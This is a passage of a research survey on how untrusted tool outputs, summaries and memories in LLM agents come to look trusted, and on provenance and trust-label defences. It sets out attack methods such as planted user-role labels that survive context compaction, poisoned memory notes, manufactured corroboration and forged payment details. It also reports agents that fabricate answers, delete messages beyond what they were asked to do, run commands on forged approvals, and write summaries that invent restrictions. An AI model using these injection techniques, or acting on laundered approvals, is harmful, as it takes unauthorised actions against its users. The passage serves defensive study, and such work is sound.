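| The same, with a checklist of common errors | 97% | 40 seconds |

The plain second attempt did best, although the agent was not told to be suspicious and did not see the first answer. It asked the same question again and got clean data. In the verifying attempts, the agent saw the first answer, marked as untrusted, and may still have been anchored by it.

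However, the poor score for simple verification is partly an artefact of the automatic scoring. On a separate set of 20 tasks, the scorer gave this procedure a success rate of 80%, while two human raters judged every answer correct, as they did for the plain second attempt. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think verifying is worse than retrying. It does show that when accuracy rises after a verification step is added, the improvement may come from the extra attempt.

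A smaller experiment varied the evidence given to the second stage, using 24 questions about three public datasets and two second-stage runs for each question. When that evidence was clean, fresh attempts were right in 48 of 48 runs, and reviews of the first attempt were right in 47 of 48. When the corruption covered every version of the relevant answer, both procedures were right in 0 of 48.

A persistently compromised API is closer to this second condition. In a larger set of 1,572 runs, the researchers corrupted each eligible result with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 cases, the agent ran a fresh and relevant check but still gave the false answer. Every such check returned corrupted evidence in 78 of these cases. The other 23 each included at least one unaltered result, but the scorer could identify the correct answer in only one of them. Most of these agents were probably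 not ignoring good evidence, because their checks had not produced any, so recording their answers as "verified" would launder the false figures.

### Independent evidence

Two checks can look independent when they are not. Tao and Yin distinguish between checks that avoid copying the suspect text, checks that perform a fresh operation, and checks that use a different original source. They count something as a check only if it performs a fresh operation and doesn't copy the suspect text, but all their tasks reuse the same source files, so the benchmark can't measure how well agents do with a separate source.

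Suppose that two price services are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same room only 0.25% of the time, and their wrong prices might still differ. If both copy their prices from one supplier, they will give the same wrong price 5% of the time. The second service then doesn't protect against the supplier's errors, but its agreement makes the price look confirmed. A formal rule that requires independent confirmation must not count such agreement.

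A separate model that reads the same text does not count as a second source. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research system used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. Its tools worked correctly, but their output left out details such as search limits and caps on the number of results. An agent that sees 20 documents, with no mention that the tool stops at 20, may well report that only 20 exist. In one test, verifying models accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90 when they read the incomplete text, and rejected them every time once the missing details were restored. No attacker was involved, but a poisoned output could mislead an agent and its verifier in the same way.

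### Checks that agents don't make

An agent may not check good evidence even when it has access to it. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 mathematics problems and replaced at most one tool result in each run with a plausible wrong one. With no verification step, accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. When the harness required the agent to reconsider before submitting its answer, both models returned to 100%. When the agent could choose whether to consult a fresh copy of the model, Haiku scored 79.3% and Sonnet 80.0%.

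The paper breaks down the probability of a correct answer, *P*(*S*), by whether the agent made any kind of check, *C*:

*P*(*S*) = *P*(*C*) *P*(*S* | *C*) + *P*(¬*C*) *P*(*S* | ¬*C*).

When agents had the option of calling a reviewer, they checked in 37 of 54 corrupted runs, usually by recalculating themselves, and got all 37 right. They got six of the 17 unchecked runs right, for a total of 43 out of 54, or about 80%. They called the reviewer only seven times.

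This favours requiring the check in the harness, but mandatory reconsideration would probably fall short of its perfect score if the API kept returning false data. The problems were easy enough for the models to solve unaided, and in 11 of the 55 mandatory runs the agent repeated the same call and received the true value, as in the plain second attempts in ToxicBench. Agents may also choose to check mainly when an error is easy to spot, which would make optional checks look more reliable than they are.

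The timing of a check also matters. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6% to 26% of runs with malfunctioning tools ended with a confident, made-up answer. This happened when the agent accepted faulty data before any retry. A second model that checked the agent against the tools' structured outputs reduced the problem, but it would be less useful if an attacker had falsified those outputs too.

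### Detection without correction

Even an agent that detects false data may keep using it. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) replayed 23-step financial advice conversations with ten users, using both genuine and manipulated market data. The main manipulation reversed the risk scores, so that speculative shares appeared safe, and added misleading figures and headlines to match.

With manipulated data, 65% to 93% of turns across seven models included a recommendation too risky for the user's stated preference. The rate was already 46% to 78% with clean data, partly because the agents had only ten shares to choose from. A standard measure of recommendation quality barely changed, because it scored each share's general merit and ignored whether it suited the user. In 1,563 turns with manipulated data, no agent explicitly questioned whether the data was reliable.

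A later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, tested whether checks would help. When prompted to verify its own work, the agent reread the same manipulated data, so the check failed. Another check compared the data with the model's existing knowledge of the shares. On one frontier model, this check flagged contamination in 99% to 100% of turns, but the recommendations were no more suitable overall.

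In the code-graph experiment, by contrast, most agents abandoned the false claim once they saw a contradiction. This may be because the two tasks required different outputs. The coding agent could report a conflict and leave the question open, but the financial agent had to return a ranked list of shares at every step, and a warning that the scores were wrong did not give it the correct ones.

*Sell Me This Stock* concludes that safe use probably requires a suitability check against a data source that the agent cannot influence. The harness could run this check by comparing each recommended share with a separate risk table and blocking the unsuitable ones, whatever the model concluded. The comparison must be fairly strict to work. In the earlier version of the study, a monitor that compared risk scores with reference values caught every complete reversal, but it allowed differences of one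 point on the five-point scale. When the false scores stayed within that allowance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still made unsuitable recommendations in 94% of turns. A stricter monitor would catch those scores, but it would also raise an alarm whenever two honest data providers rated a share slightly differently.

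## How does untrusted content come to look trusted as it passes from step to step?

Untrusted content can come to look trusted when a later step judges it by the component that delivered it rather than by its original source. In an example from Chinaei, an agent makes three tool calls. It first reads an inbox in which one message asks for a $50,000 wire transfer. It then passes the message to a formatting tool, which produces a tidy summary, and emails that summary to the company's finance department.

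Anyone can write to the inbox, so the message is untrusted. But the finance department receives a neatly formatted request from the company's own assistant, with nothing to show that an outsider wrote it.

### Looking one step back

Chinaei tested two checks on the final call. The simpler one approved a call if its text had already appeared in the agent's record of earlier tool calls. The formatted summary was already in that record, so the check allowed the email to be sent. A check like this can catch text that the model invented, but it doesn't trace where a tool got its material.

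This baseline was so weak that it would probably have approved the message even if it hadn't been formatted. In another of Chinaei's scenarios, it accepted an attacker's email address just because the address had appeared in a contact record. A stricter check would approve text only if the company trusts the tool that produced it. This would stop a message copied straight from the inbox but still approve the formatted version, because the formatting tool belongs to the company and worked correctly.

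A check has to go back another step to find the email, from the outgoing message to the formatting tool and then to the inbox. Chinaei's second check does this by following a dependency graph and giving the message the trust level of its least trusted ancestor, and it blocked the message. The evaluation used three hand-made scenarios and ran no language model, so it shows what each check can represent, but not how many legitimate messages the second check would block.

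The problem can also arise inside a single tool result. In the contact record, the name was trusted, but an outsider had supplied the address. A check that assigns one trust level to the whole record will be wrong about one of the two fields.

Tracing further back works only if the graph has the right links. Chinaei's method assumes that the list of earlier results used in each call is already known. In a working agent, the model writes the text for the formatting tool and may reword the email, so the harness has to work out where that text came from. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that software logged as they happened, links that a model or a person inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared itself, for instance by citing a source. If the link from the email to the formatting tool is missing, even a complete trace back through the graph ends at the formatting tool, which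 is trusted.

Limits on permission can also be lost between steps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment, and the agent hands the job to a finance sub-agent without saying that its own permission was read-only. The sub-agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with real authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The payment service can confirm which program is calling, but it has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

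### Three laundering channels

Yedidel Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* names three channels through which an agent's memory can lose track of what is untrusted.

In self-summarisation, the agent rewrites untrusted material as its own note. In Louck's example, a web page contains a planted instruction to send out customer data whenever backups come up. The agent saves a note about the page in its own words. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, and the agent recalls the note and sends the data. The rewriting removes the original's suspicious look and its link to the page. Hu found that ordinary summaries can cause similar losses without an attacker. Dabirsiaghi reports that the harness in some coding agents makes the problem worse by turning role tags into plain text before asking for a summary.

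In a trusted-tool echo, a trusted tool returns content that an attacker controls, as the formatting tool does in Chinaei's chain. The record correctly shows that the tool returned the text, but a later step treats the tool as the text's origin, so the text appears to come from a trusted source.

Some real tools combine the two channels. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) examined how Anthropic's coding agent fetched web pages at the time. The tool converted a page to plain text and passed it to a small language model, along with the agent's question and an instruction to answer concisely with only short quotations. The main agent therefore received the small model's paraphrase of the page as the result of a built-in tool.

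In manufactured corroboration, the attacker plants several items that agree with each other. The system may have recorded each one as untrusted, but the attacker has faked their independence, so one person's claim looks like a consensus.

Louck tested these channels on eight models. With no defence, 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones led the agent to take the attacker's chosen action. A defence that scored the content of each memory stopped all the direct attacks but left the success rate of laundered ones at 68%. This is partly because Louck's defence accepted any value that two items agreed on, so manufactured corroboration was bound to beat it.

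In a second, more convincing test, Louck had a language model rate each memory for malice and varied the score at which the system would block it. At settings that let every legitimate action through, at least 26% of laundered attacks also succeeded. The system blocked every attack only at a setting that also blocked every legitimate action. A plausible explanation is that rewriting makes harmful memories read much like harmless ones, though the test was small, with 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

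Other defences ignore the content and follow the links between items. They need a rule for items whose links are unclear, and Louck compared two on three models. The first four rows show the attacker's success rate, and the last row shows the share of legitimate actions that went ahead when the origin of the data was unclear.

| | Allow unclear items | Refuse unclear items |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 0% | 0% |
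| Self-summarisation | 78% | 0% |
| Trusted-tool echo | 74% | 74% |
| Manufactured corroboration | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate actions, unclear origin | 100% | 0% |

Refusing unclear items stops self-summarisation but also blocks every legitimate action in the last row. It doesn't stop the echo, because the echo's link is clear and leads to a trusted tool. Louck's own defence, which belongs with the rules for restoring trust, assigns each item a fixed status based on how it first arrived.

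### Agreement from a single source

Manufactured corroboration works only if models treat repetition as independent support. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested this with 80 false claims about invented people, so no model could check them from memory. They showed models each claim in one or more news reports and asked whether it was true. In some trials, they added a note that all the reports came from one story. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claim.

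| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with note | Three rewordings | Three rewordings, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

For the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, three copies of one report were far more persuasive than a single report, but ten copies were less persuasive than three. The note made no significant difference. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, so the variety of outlet names seems to have influenced it more than repetition did.

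Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. The rise in acceptance from one report to three copies was not statistically significant, and the note eliminated its acceptance of copied claims. But it accepted every claim that arrived in three different wordings, and still accepted 36% of those claims when told the three versions were rewrites of one story. All four models are old, and newer ones may do better.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most models discount exact repetition. This gives some protection against crude copying, but not against rewording, which agents do whenever they summarise. Rewording can also defeat software. Metales and colleagues used a detector for near-identical text that matched 92% of lightly edited news articles to their originals, but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten.

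Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same material. In experiments reported in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they took a majority vote and when a judge reviewed their answers, even though the judge could see the original material.

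### How a model's claim can support itself

A system can also produce false support for its own guesses, with no attacker involved. This is the main subject of Romanchuk and Bondar, whose "risk expert" tool passed off a model's guess as an observation. Their argument starts from warrant, meaning the grounds for accepting a claim *P*, which they write as

warrant(*P*) = ⟨*O*, *I*⟩.

Here *O* is the set of observations that support the claim, and *I* is the set of inference rules that lead from them to the claim. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new, independently validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation. Sending the claim through a tool call adds neither.

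Romanchuk and Bondar then make three assumptions about how agent software typically works:

1. The system treats the agent's statements and its tools' outputs as the same kind of thing, so either can take the place of the other.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It gives each claim a status, such as "assert" or "refuse", and text generated by a model can affect that status.

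Suppose an agent guesses that a hotel has closed. It consults an "availability expert", a second language model with no access to the hotel or its records, which replies that the hotel has probably closed. Under the second assumption, the system stores this reply as an observation. Under the third, the observation can raise the agent's guess to something it may assert. Under the first, the system cannot detect that the observation is also a guess. The agent then tells the user that the hotel has closed, although neither model has received any new information about it.

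Romanchuk and Bondar call this self-licensing. Under their theorem, it is inevitable in any system that fits the three assumptions. A more capable expert wouldn't help, because it would have no more access to the hotel than the first one.

The argument also needs a premise missing from the numbered list: some of the tools must be language models. An agent with only a thermometer and a calculator could fit all three assumptions without a model's guess coming back as an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that the second assumption causes trouble only when a system includes such tools. Many systems include them. Claude Code's page-fetching tool contained a model, and Cloudflare's *agent tools*, a page of developer documentation, describes a standard function that lets one model call another agent as a tool.

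"Inevitable" is still too strong. The proof describes a way a claim can end up supporting itself and shows that the assumptions allow it, but doesn't show that this will happen in every such agent.

### Is a second model's agreement worthless?

Whether the expert's reply is circular depends on what the expert relied on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* describes a narrower kind of circularity, in which one claim can't lend justification to a second because a person needs independent justification for the second before they can accept the first. If the availability expert simply takes the agent's word that the hotel has closed, its reply adds nothing to the agent's own grounds. But if the expert's training data included a news report about the closure, its reply has a basis that the agent's guess may have lacked. Romanchuk and Bondar would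 treat the two cases alike because they classify a claim by the kind of process that produced it.

Experiments on model judges suggest that a second model's opinion is weak evidence but still worth something. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that shared errors inflate scores because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. The effect was strongest between models from the same provider or family.

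Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that it is "structurally unsound" for one model to judge another in a system that doesn't separate kinds of claim. These results count against that conclusion if it means the judge's opinion has no value. Their narrower point holds up well. A system should not store the judge's opinion as an observation of the world, because a later step will then give it far too much weight.

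### Three classes of tool

Their proposed remedy is for the system to record what kind of tool produced each result. They define three classes:

- An observer reports on the state of the outside world, like a sensor or a database query.
- A computation applies a fixed procedure to existing observations, like sorting hotels by price.
- A generator produces new claims, as a language model does.

Results from observers and computations, but not from generators, may count as observations. A system that enforced this rule would never store the availability expert's reply as an observation, so the agent's guess would still be treated as a guess. The theorem therefore applies only to systems that don't make these distinctions.

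The rule might not stop the email in Chinaei's chain. Reading an inbox is an observation, because the message really is there, and formatting is a computation if the tool rearranges text by fixed rules. Both results could count as observations, so the request for money would reach the finance department still classed as one. But reading the inbox shows only that somebody asked for a transfer, not that the company owed anyone money.

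*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) marks each claim in its records as an observation, an attributed report or a hypothesis. The email's request would be an attributed report. The paper states that these types do not certify that a claim is correct.

Databases raise the same difficulty. A database query returns whatever somebody put in the database, including planted entries like those in *Oracle Poisoning*, although Romanchuk and Bondar write that it returns the actual state of the world. They seem to recognise the problem, since their sample code gives strong warrant only to an observer's "confirmed" results, but they don't explain what would confirm a result. Classifying tools can remove circular support, but it doesn't catch a false record returned by a genuine observer.

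Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, identify a related gap in defences that control which data reaches which tool. Their example is an agent that reviews research papers. A paper that boasts about its own importance might win a better review without causing a single unauthorised tool call. They propose a further requirement, judgment integrity:

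*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*).

Here *q* is the user's request, *d* is the material the agent reads, *δ* is an addition that should not affect the right answer, and *J* is the agent's decision. For example, a boast added to the material under review should not change the review. In the paper's comparison, CaMeL, a design that plans tool calls from the user's request alone, fully controls instructions and data flow but does not enforce this requirement. The requirement also seems not to cover false facts, because a falsified hotel price, unlike a boast, is relevant to the task.

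Assigning sources to the right category automatically is also hard. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a system that infers where the data in a tool call came from, using exact matching, hand-written rules and a language model for the remaining cases. On 20 real tools, it was right 77.4% of the time. It chooses the less trusted category in uncertain cases, so some of its errors probably block good data rather than let bad data through.

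### How much weight does a faithful summary deserve?

Romanchuk and Bondar claim that warrant does not automatically survive interpretation, so the system has to do something to preserve it. They seem to leave some room for a faithful summary of a reliable document to count as evidence, even if a language model's output can never be an observation. Their sample code rates a generator's output as "weak", and they say that interpretation need not destroy knowledge.

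Two conditions from the philosophy of testimony, reference and causation, help separate good summaries from empty opinions. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, applies them to models' reports about themselves. Roughly, a report must be about the thing it describes, and that thing must have helped cause the report. A summary of a web page can meet both conditions, since a different page would have led to a different summary. The availability expert's reply fails the second because the state of the hotel played no part in producing it.

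A faithful summary is therefore good evidence of what its source said. How much it reveals about the world depends on the source. Suppose a travel page reports a closure for 50% of hotels that have closed and 5% of hotels that are still open. A report of closure is then ten times as likely if the hotel has closed. Suppose also that a model's summary mentions a closure 95% of the time when the page does, and 1% of the time when it doesn't. For the summary, the ratio is

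(0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 8.4.

The summary is slightly weaker evidence than the page, but far better than nothing. But if an attacker would have planted the claim whether or not the hotel had closed, the likelihood ratio is 1 for both the page and the summary, so neither is evidence that the hotel closed, however faithful the summary is.

Laundering can exaggerate the support for a claim. With the same figures, an agent that treats the page and its summary as independent sources would multiply the ratios and get about 84. The correct figure is still 10, because the summary adds no evidence once the agent has read the page.

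The system around a model can preserve much of a summary's value. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) compares a clinician who consults a language model on its own with one who uses the same model inside a more careful system. That system retrieves passages from an accredited clinical guideline, displays them separately from the model's text, and points out conflicts between sources. The clinician must check and sign each statement before it enters the medical record. The model is no better in the second case, but the clinician can compare its summary with the source, and the signature provides a record of the check.

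## What is lost when an agent summarises or stores what it has read?

When an agent summarises or stores what it has read, it can lose the record of who made a claim and whether anyone checked it. In some agents, the harness's code discards this information before a model writes the summary, and a programmer can fix that. In others, the model receives the information but leaves it out of the summary. Better code can't make a model write complete summaries, so the harness has to store the information separately from the summary's text.

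### Compaction and long-term memory

During compaction, the harness usually has a model summarise the older part of the conversation, then removes the original from the context. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, describe such a summary as a prediction of what the session will need later, and that prediction can be wrong. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, mention a case from February 2026 in which an email agent's context was compacted and it lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

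Long-term memory lasts beyond a single session. A model writes notes to a store, and the harness adds the relevant ones to the context days or weeks later. Many systems keep these notes as plain text.

Suppose the user tells the agent in one session that a hotel has closed, and in another session the agent reads this in a guest review. The agent could reasonably summarise either as "The hotel has closed". If it writes that sentence both times, no later model, however capable, can tell from the sentence alone whether the claim came from the user or the review. The agent could add "according to a guest review", but the format doesn't require it, and the next summary might drop the phrase.

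A summary can also turn the agent's own open question into a finding. Woolford and Suzuki studied a coding session in which the agent had settled on a solution but had not started building it when compaction happened. They replayed the session from that point with different compaction methods. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but in only 13 of 35 with the default summary of pi, an open-source coding agent. These summaries restated an open question as a negative finding, and one agent later wrote that it had "confirmed" the point itself. With a method that preserved the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, the agent kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs. This was one case with a fairly small model, and Woolford and Suzuki designed the better method themselves.

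### When the harness erases the speaker

Dabirsiaghi tested nine coding-agent harnesses to see whether a false approval planted in a tool output would enter the summary as the user's own words. Every harness starts with a list of messages, each with its role in a separate field. Before summarising, five of them (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) join the messages into one string, with a text label in front of each to show who is speaking. They don't alter text in a tool output that looks like one of these labels, so an attacker who controls a web page or file can imitate the label for a user's message.

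The other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) give the summariser a list of messages, each with its role still in a separate field. Text inside a tool output cannot change that field.

With the same planted text and the same three models, the flattening harnesses recorded the approval as the user's in 87% to 100% of runs, while the harnesses with typed roles never did. Each harness had 15 runs. A language model judged the summaries, and a second model agreed with it on all 18 that the second model checked.

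Another test shows that the imitated label is the main cause. With pi's summary prompt, laundering occurred 87% of the time when the planted text had the label and 6% of the time when it didn't. Once a false claim was in a summary, further summarising rarely changed its attribution. The judge's verdict stayed the same through five rounds of compaction in 52 of 54 cases, so the first compaction is the most important one to protect.

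### Whether the agent acts on the false memory

A false approval in memory does harm only if the agent acts on it. Most of Dabirsiaghi's tests of this used the harnesses' real summary prompts and reproduced how each harness prepares a conversation for the summariser, but the conversations were artificial and the summariser ran on demand. The summary then went to a simple test agent that could run commands without asking permission. The results show what a model does when no other safeguard can stop it. A harness that runs commands in a sandbox with no network access would block some of these actions.

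Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole sequence in the real pi program, with a scripted user and a web page fetched over a network. In three of six sessions with planted text, the agent refused to run a command before compaction and ran it afterwards. This happened in none of the five comparable sessions without planted text. In a sixth session without planted text, the agent ran the command before any compaction, so that session could not test the effect.

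The live test is weak evidence by itself because its groups are small. If the planted text had made no difference, all three successes would still have fallen in the poisoned group about one time in eight. The live sessions were also short, and the scripted user triggered compaction manually. But the staged runs also suggest that the planted text had an effect, because the test agent never ran the command in a clean staged run.

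Several things made the agent less likely to act on the false approval:

- Long sessions reduced the rate. In staged runs with pi, the agent ran the command five times out of five after a conversation of about 26,000 tokens, and two out of five after about 263,000. The false approval reached the summary every time. A genuine approval from the user produced the same rates, so the agent was probably being more cautious in general and had not detected the forgery.
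- The agent's own security checks helped when they survived the summary. In the live sessions they survived about half the time. When Dabirsiaghi put a thorough written inspection into the conversation, only one of 40 attacks succeeded.
- The agent was more careful with obviously harmful commands. In live testing it never ran one that would have stolen credentials, even when its memory contained the approval.
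- The user's next message mattered. After a bare acknowledgement, the agent did not run the command in any of three sessions.

A claimed inspection is difficult to forge because a summariser can compare it with the tool results in the conversation. Some summaries did point out that a planted claim of inspection had no support. But a summariser has nothing to compare a claimed approval with, because people can approve things without giving evidence.

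### Repairing the code

The smallest fix is to escape role labels in tool outputs. Before flattening the conversation, the harness changes any text in a tool output that looks like a label, so that the summariser can't mistake it for a real one. Dabirsiaghi expects escaped text to behave like planted text with no label. That would greatly reduce laundering, though not always to zero. In an artificial setup that flattened the conversation and used Gemini CLI's prompt without its rule against injections, unlabelled text was still laundered 28% of the time.

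A more thorough repair is to keep the roles typed all the way to the summariser, as four of the nine harnesses already do.

The harness can also check the finished summary. It still has the user's real messages in storage, so it can compare them with every claim that the summary attributes to the user. If a claim resembles the untrusted text more than it resembles anything the user wrote, the harness keeps the claim but stops attributing it to the user. This check caught 77% of laundered claims and wrongly removed the attribution from 2% of legitimate ones. The legitimate claims came from only four sessions, and an attacker who imitated the user's wording would probably evade the check more often. Requiring an exact match with the user's messages doesn't work, because good summaries paraphrase, and that version rejected 72% to 100% of legitimate content.

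Telling the summariser to ignore injected instructions was less effective. When Dabirsiaghi added Gemini CLI's rule to the flattened setup, laundering fell from 53% to 46% with an Anthropic model, 83% to 62% with an OpenAI model, and 86% to 60% with a Zhipu model.

### The role of the summary itself

Typed roles protect the summariser's input, but the harness must also assign a role to the finished summary when it returns the summary to the context. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and the harness inserted the summary as a user message every time. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code do the same, so three of the four harnesses that resisted Dabirsiaghi's attack still present text written by a model as if the user had written it.

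Putting a summary in the user's position is a serious problem for security software that reads the latest user message to work out what the user has permitted. Fei and colleagues tested Progent, which turns a user's request into a policy, a list of allowed actions. In banking tests, Progent named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 policies when the summary was in the user's position, and in none of 28 when the same summaries appeared as tool results.

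In another test, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice contained a different account number, planted as ordinary data. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from the summary, it allowed a payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the policy and in 59% with another. It never allowed that payment when it worked from the user's own messages.

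A better summariser would not solve this. Let *p*_L be the probability that a system permits a payment when a legitimate source wrote the notice, and *p*_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. Fei and colleagues prove that for any system that judges only from the text,

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A).

*P*_L and *P*_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two situations, and TV is the total variation distance between them. This distance is 0 if the two situations look identical and 1 if a reader could always tell them apart. If an attacker copies the form of a genuine notice perfectly, the distance is 0 and the system permits the forged payment as often as the genuine one.

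The experiments fit this result. Two of OpenAI's more capable models flagged planted instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. They mostly failed to flag an account number written as plain data, which looks like any other account number.

Fei and colleagues therefore give the agent the summary but give the permission check only the user's original messages, copied word for word. Each message carries a cryptographic tag that the harness added when the message arrived. The check permits nothing if a tag is invalid or if a message is missing or out of order. None of 40 replayed attacks succeeded while the agent was reading a summary.

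OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex on October 15, 2026, so that the model that reviews Codex's actions now treats summaries as the assistant's words. When Fei and colleagues put a made-up user instruction into stored summaries, the older reviewer approved 5 of 33 harmful calls and the newer one approved none.

Neither change helps much if the user asks the agent to pay whatever account is on the invoice. The request then doesn't include the account number, so someone has to verify that the invoice is genuine.

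### What the model omits or invents

Even a harness that handles roles correctly depends on a model to write the summary. Hu measured how often ordinary summaries and memory notes drop the warning that a claim is unverified. Each test began with a claim, clearly marked as unverified, that some action was authorised. Two strong models judged 60 summaries and 250 memory notes written by smaller models.

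The summarisers lost the "unverified" status in 10% to 13% of outputs. Most of these failures came from the smallest of the five models, which lost it in five to seven of its 12 summaries. Three of the others never lost it. Models that compressed notes for memory lost the status in 36% to 90% of outputs. All of these were older open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters, so current models may do better.

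A summary can also keep the warning but separate it from the claim. One of Hu's summarisers preserved the wording 98% of the time, but often stated that the action was authorised and mentioned only at the end that verification was unavailable. In Hu's tests, models that reviewed risky actions generally approved more of them when the claim had lost its warning.

Models sometimes add rules as well. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared agents' summaries with a record of what the agents were allowed to do. On new tasks, two small open-weight models invented a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, and a permission in 0.1% and 1.3%. In one case, a colleague approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary still listed the change as approved. The true rates could be higher, because the reviewers read only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged.

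Clearer instructions prevented many of the invented restrictions. The agents' original instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one that explained where such requirements come from, the rate fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

Errors can build up when an agent keeps updating its memory without rereading the original material. In an example from Cerruti and colleagues, a manager allows an employee to buy lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limits the permission to lunches. A purchasing record later lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that maintains the memory adds refreshments to the permission, although the record has no authority to change it.

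Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models on cases like this in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, with memory stored as structured records. Agents carried out 0.8% of unauthorised requests when the models wrote the memory in one go from the full history, and 27.7% when the models updated it piece by piece. When the memory contained a false permission, agents acted on it in 99% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, agents did so in one of 390 trials.

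Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three updates reduced unauthorised actions to 4.3%, but it required up to three times as much input, and the harness must keep the original history. New errors can also enter soon after a rebuild. In a small follow-up on purchasing, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% when two more updates followed the rebuild.

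### Keeping the source and status in separate fields

Hu proposes that systems keep each claim's verification status attached to it as structured data. The hotel note would then have three fields: the claim (the hotel has closed), its source (a guest review) and its status (unverified). The note needs the status as well as the source because Hu found that naming a claim's source was usually a weaker warning than stating that nobody had verified it. Wang and colleagues would also record when the agent wrote each memory, how it has changed, where the agent has used it, and any event that made it invalid.

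The harness has to copy these fields itself, because a model can drop or change them when it rewrites the text. Hu tried writing the status as a labelled field in the text and passing it through a summariser. Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in 85% to 88% of outputs, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 10%. When Hu wrote the status in ordinary sentences instead, Qwen preserved it in 20% to 25% of outputs and Llama in 100%. Hu did not build a system that carries the status outside the text, so its benefit remains untested there.

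Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, built a memory that stores exact passages from past conversations separately from the claims a model draws from them. Only the claims can serve as facts, and every claim *x* must satisfy

∅ ≠ sup(*x*) ⊆ *S*,

where *S* is the set of stored passages and sup(*x*) is the set that supports the claim. In other words, each claim must point to at least one real passage. On a test of long conversations, this memory averaged 48.3 points out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. On questions about contradictory information it scored 32.3, compared with 20.6. The test measured ordinary question answering and included no attacks.

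A claim can link to a passage that does not support it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that a model may omit links to relevant evidence, and that facts that are each well supported may not justify a claim that combines them. For example, one review might report that a hotel's pool is closed and another that repairs will last until June. A memory that the pool is closed until June would cite two real reviews, but the repairs might be to the roof.

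Structured records can also preserve mistakes. The records that Cerruti and colleagues tested included source identifiers, yet with piecemeal updates they led to more unauthorised actions than free text did (27.7% compared with 14.9%). The structure made wrong permissions easier to find, but someone still had to compare them with the original history.

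## Can labels on data stop a laundered result from causing an action?

Labels can stop a laundered result if the harness attaches the right label when the data arrives and copies it at every later step. The decision to allow a call then doesn't depend on how trustworthy the text looks or which tool handled it last. In published tests, systems that enforce labels before each tool call stopped nearly all injected actions but completed fewer legitimate tasks. These systems do not protect against a false value that arrived with a trusted label.

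### The lowest level wins

A result takes the lowest trust level among all its inputs, and a sink refuses data below the level it requires. This is Biba's inequality applied to tool calls. Chinaei built it into the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a program that sits between an agent and its tools and examines every call. For a call *v*, ARM computes

MinTrust(*v*) = min τ(*u*), taken over every data item *u* that *v* descends from.

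Here τ(*u*) is the level that the harness gave item *u* when it arrived, and the dependency graph shows which items *v* descends from. ARM blocks the call if the result is below a threshold, which by default is the level of a trusted tool's output.

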